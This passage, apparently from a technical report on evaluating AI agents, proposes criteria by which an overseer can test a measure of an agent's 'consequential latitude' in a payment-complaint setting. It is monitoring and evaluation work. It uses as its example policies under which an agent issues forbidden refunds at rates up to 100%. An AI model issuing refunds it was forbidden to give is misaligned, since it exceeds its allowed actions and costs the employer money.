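The table doesn't show variation between training seeds, which can only be measured across a group of policies. If A, B, C and D came from four seeds of one training recipe, their pooled entropy would be 1.08 nats, with 0.30 from variation within the policies and 0.78 from variation between them. The table also doesn't show the effect of rewording the complaint, because it covers the agent's response to only one version of one complaint.

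A measure of consequential latitude should meet three criteria, and an overseer can test each of them.

- **It ignores harmless rewording.** If the agent confirms the same payment in eight phrasings instead of one, the measure should stay the same. The entropy of the text rises from zero to 2.08 nats, so it fails. The entropy of the consequence classes passes if the classes come from payment records.
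- **It responds to consequential change.** Replacing policy D with policy B should change the measure substantially. Entropy and consistency both stay the same, even when the observer calculates them over the two consequence classes. The rate of forbidden refunds rises from 0% to 100%. The change from D to C also shows up in this rate, but only over hundreds of runs.
- **It forecasts behaviour on new cases.** A measure taken on one set of complaints should improve forecasts for another set, preferably from real use. It should also do better than a simple alternative, such as the previous version's rate or the average rate of other models. The overseer should compare harm as well as log loss. If the rate of forbidden refunds rises from 1% to 5%, continuing to forecast 1% adds only 0.04 nats to the expected loss per case, but the employer overpays five times as much.
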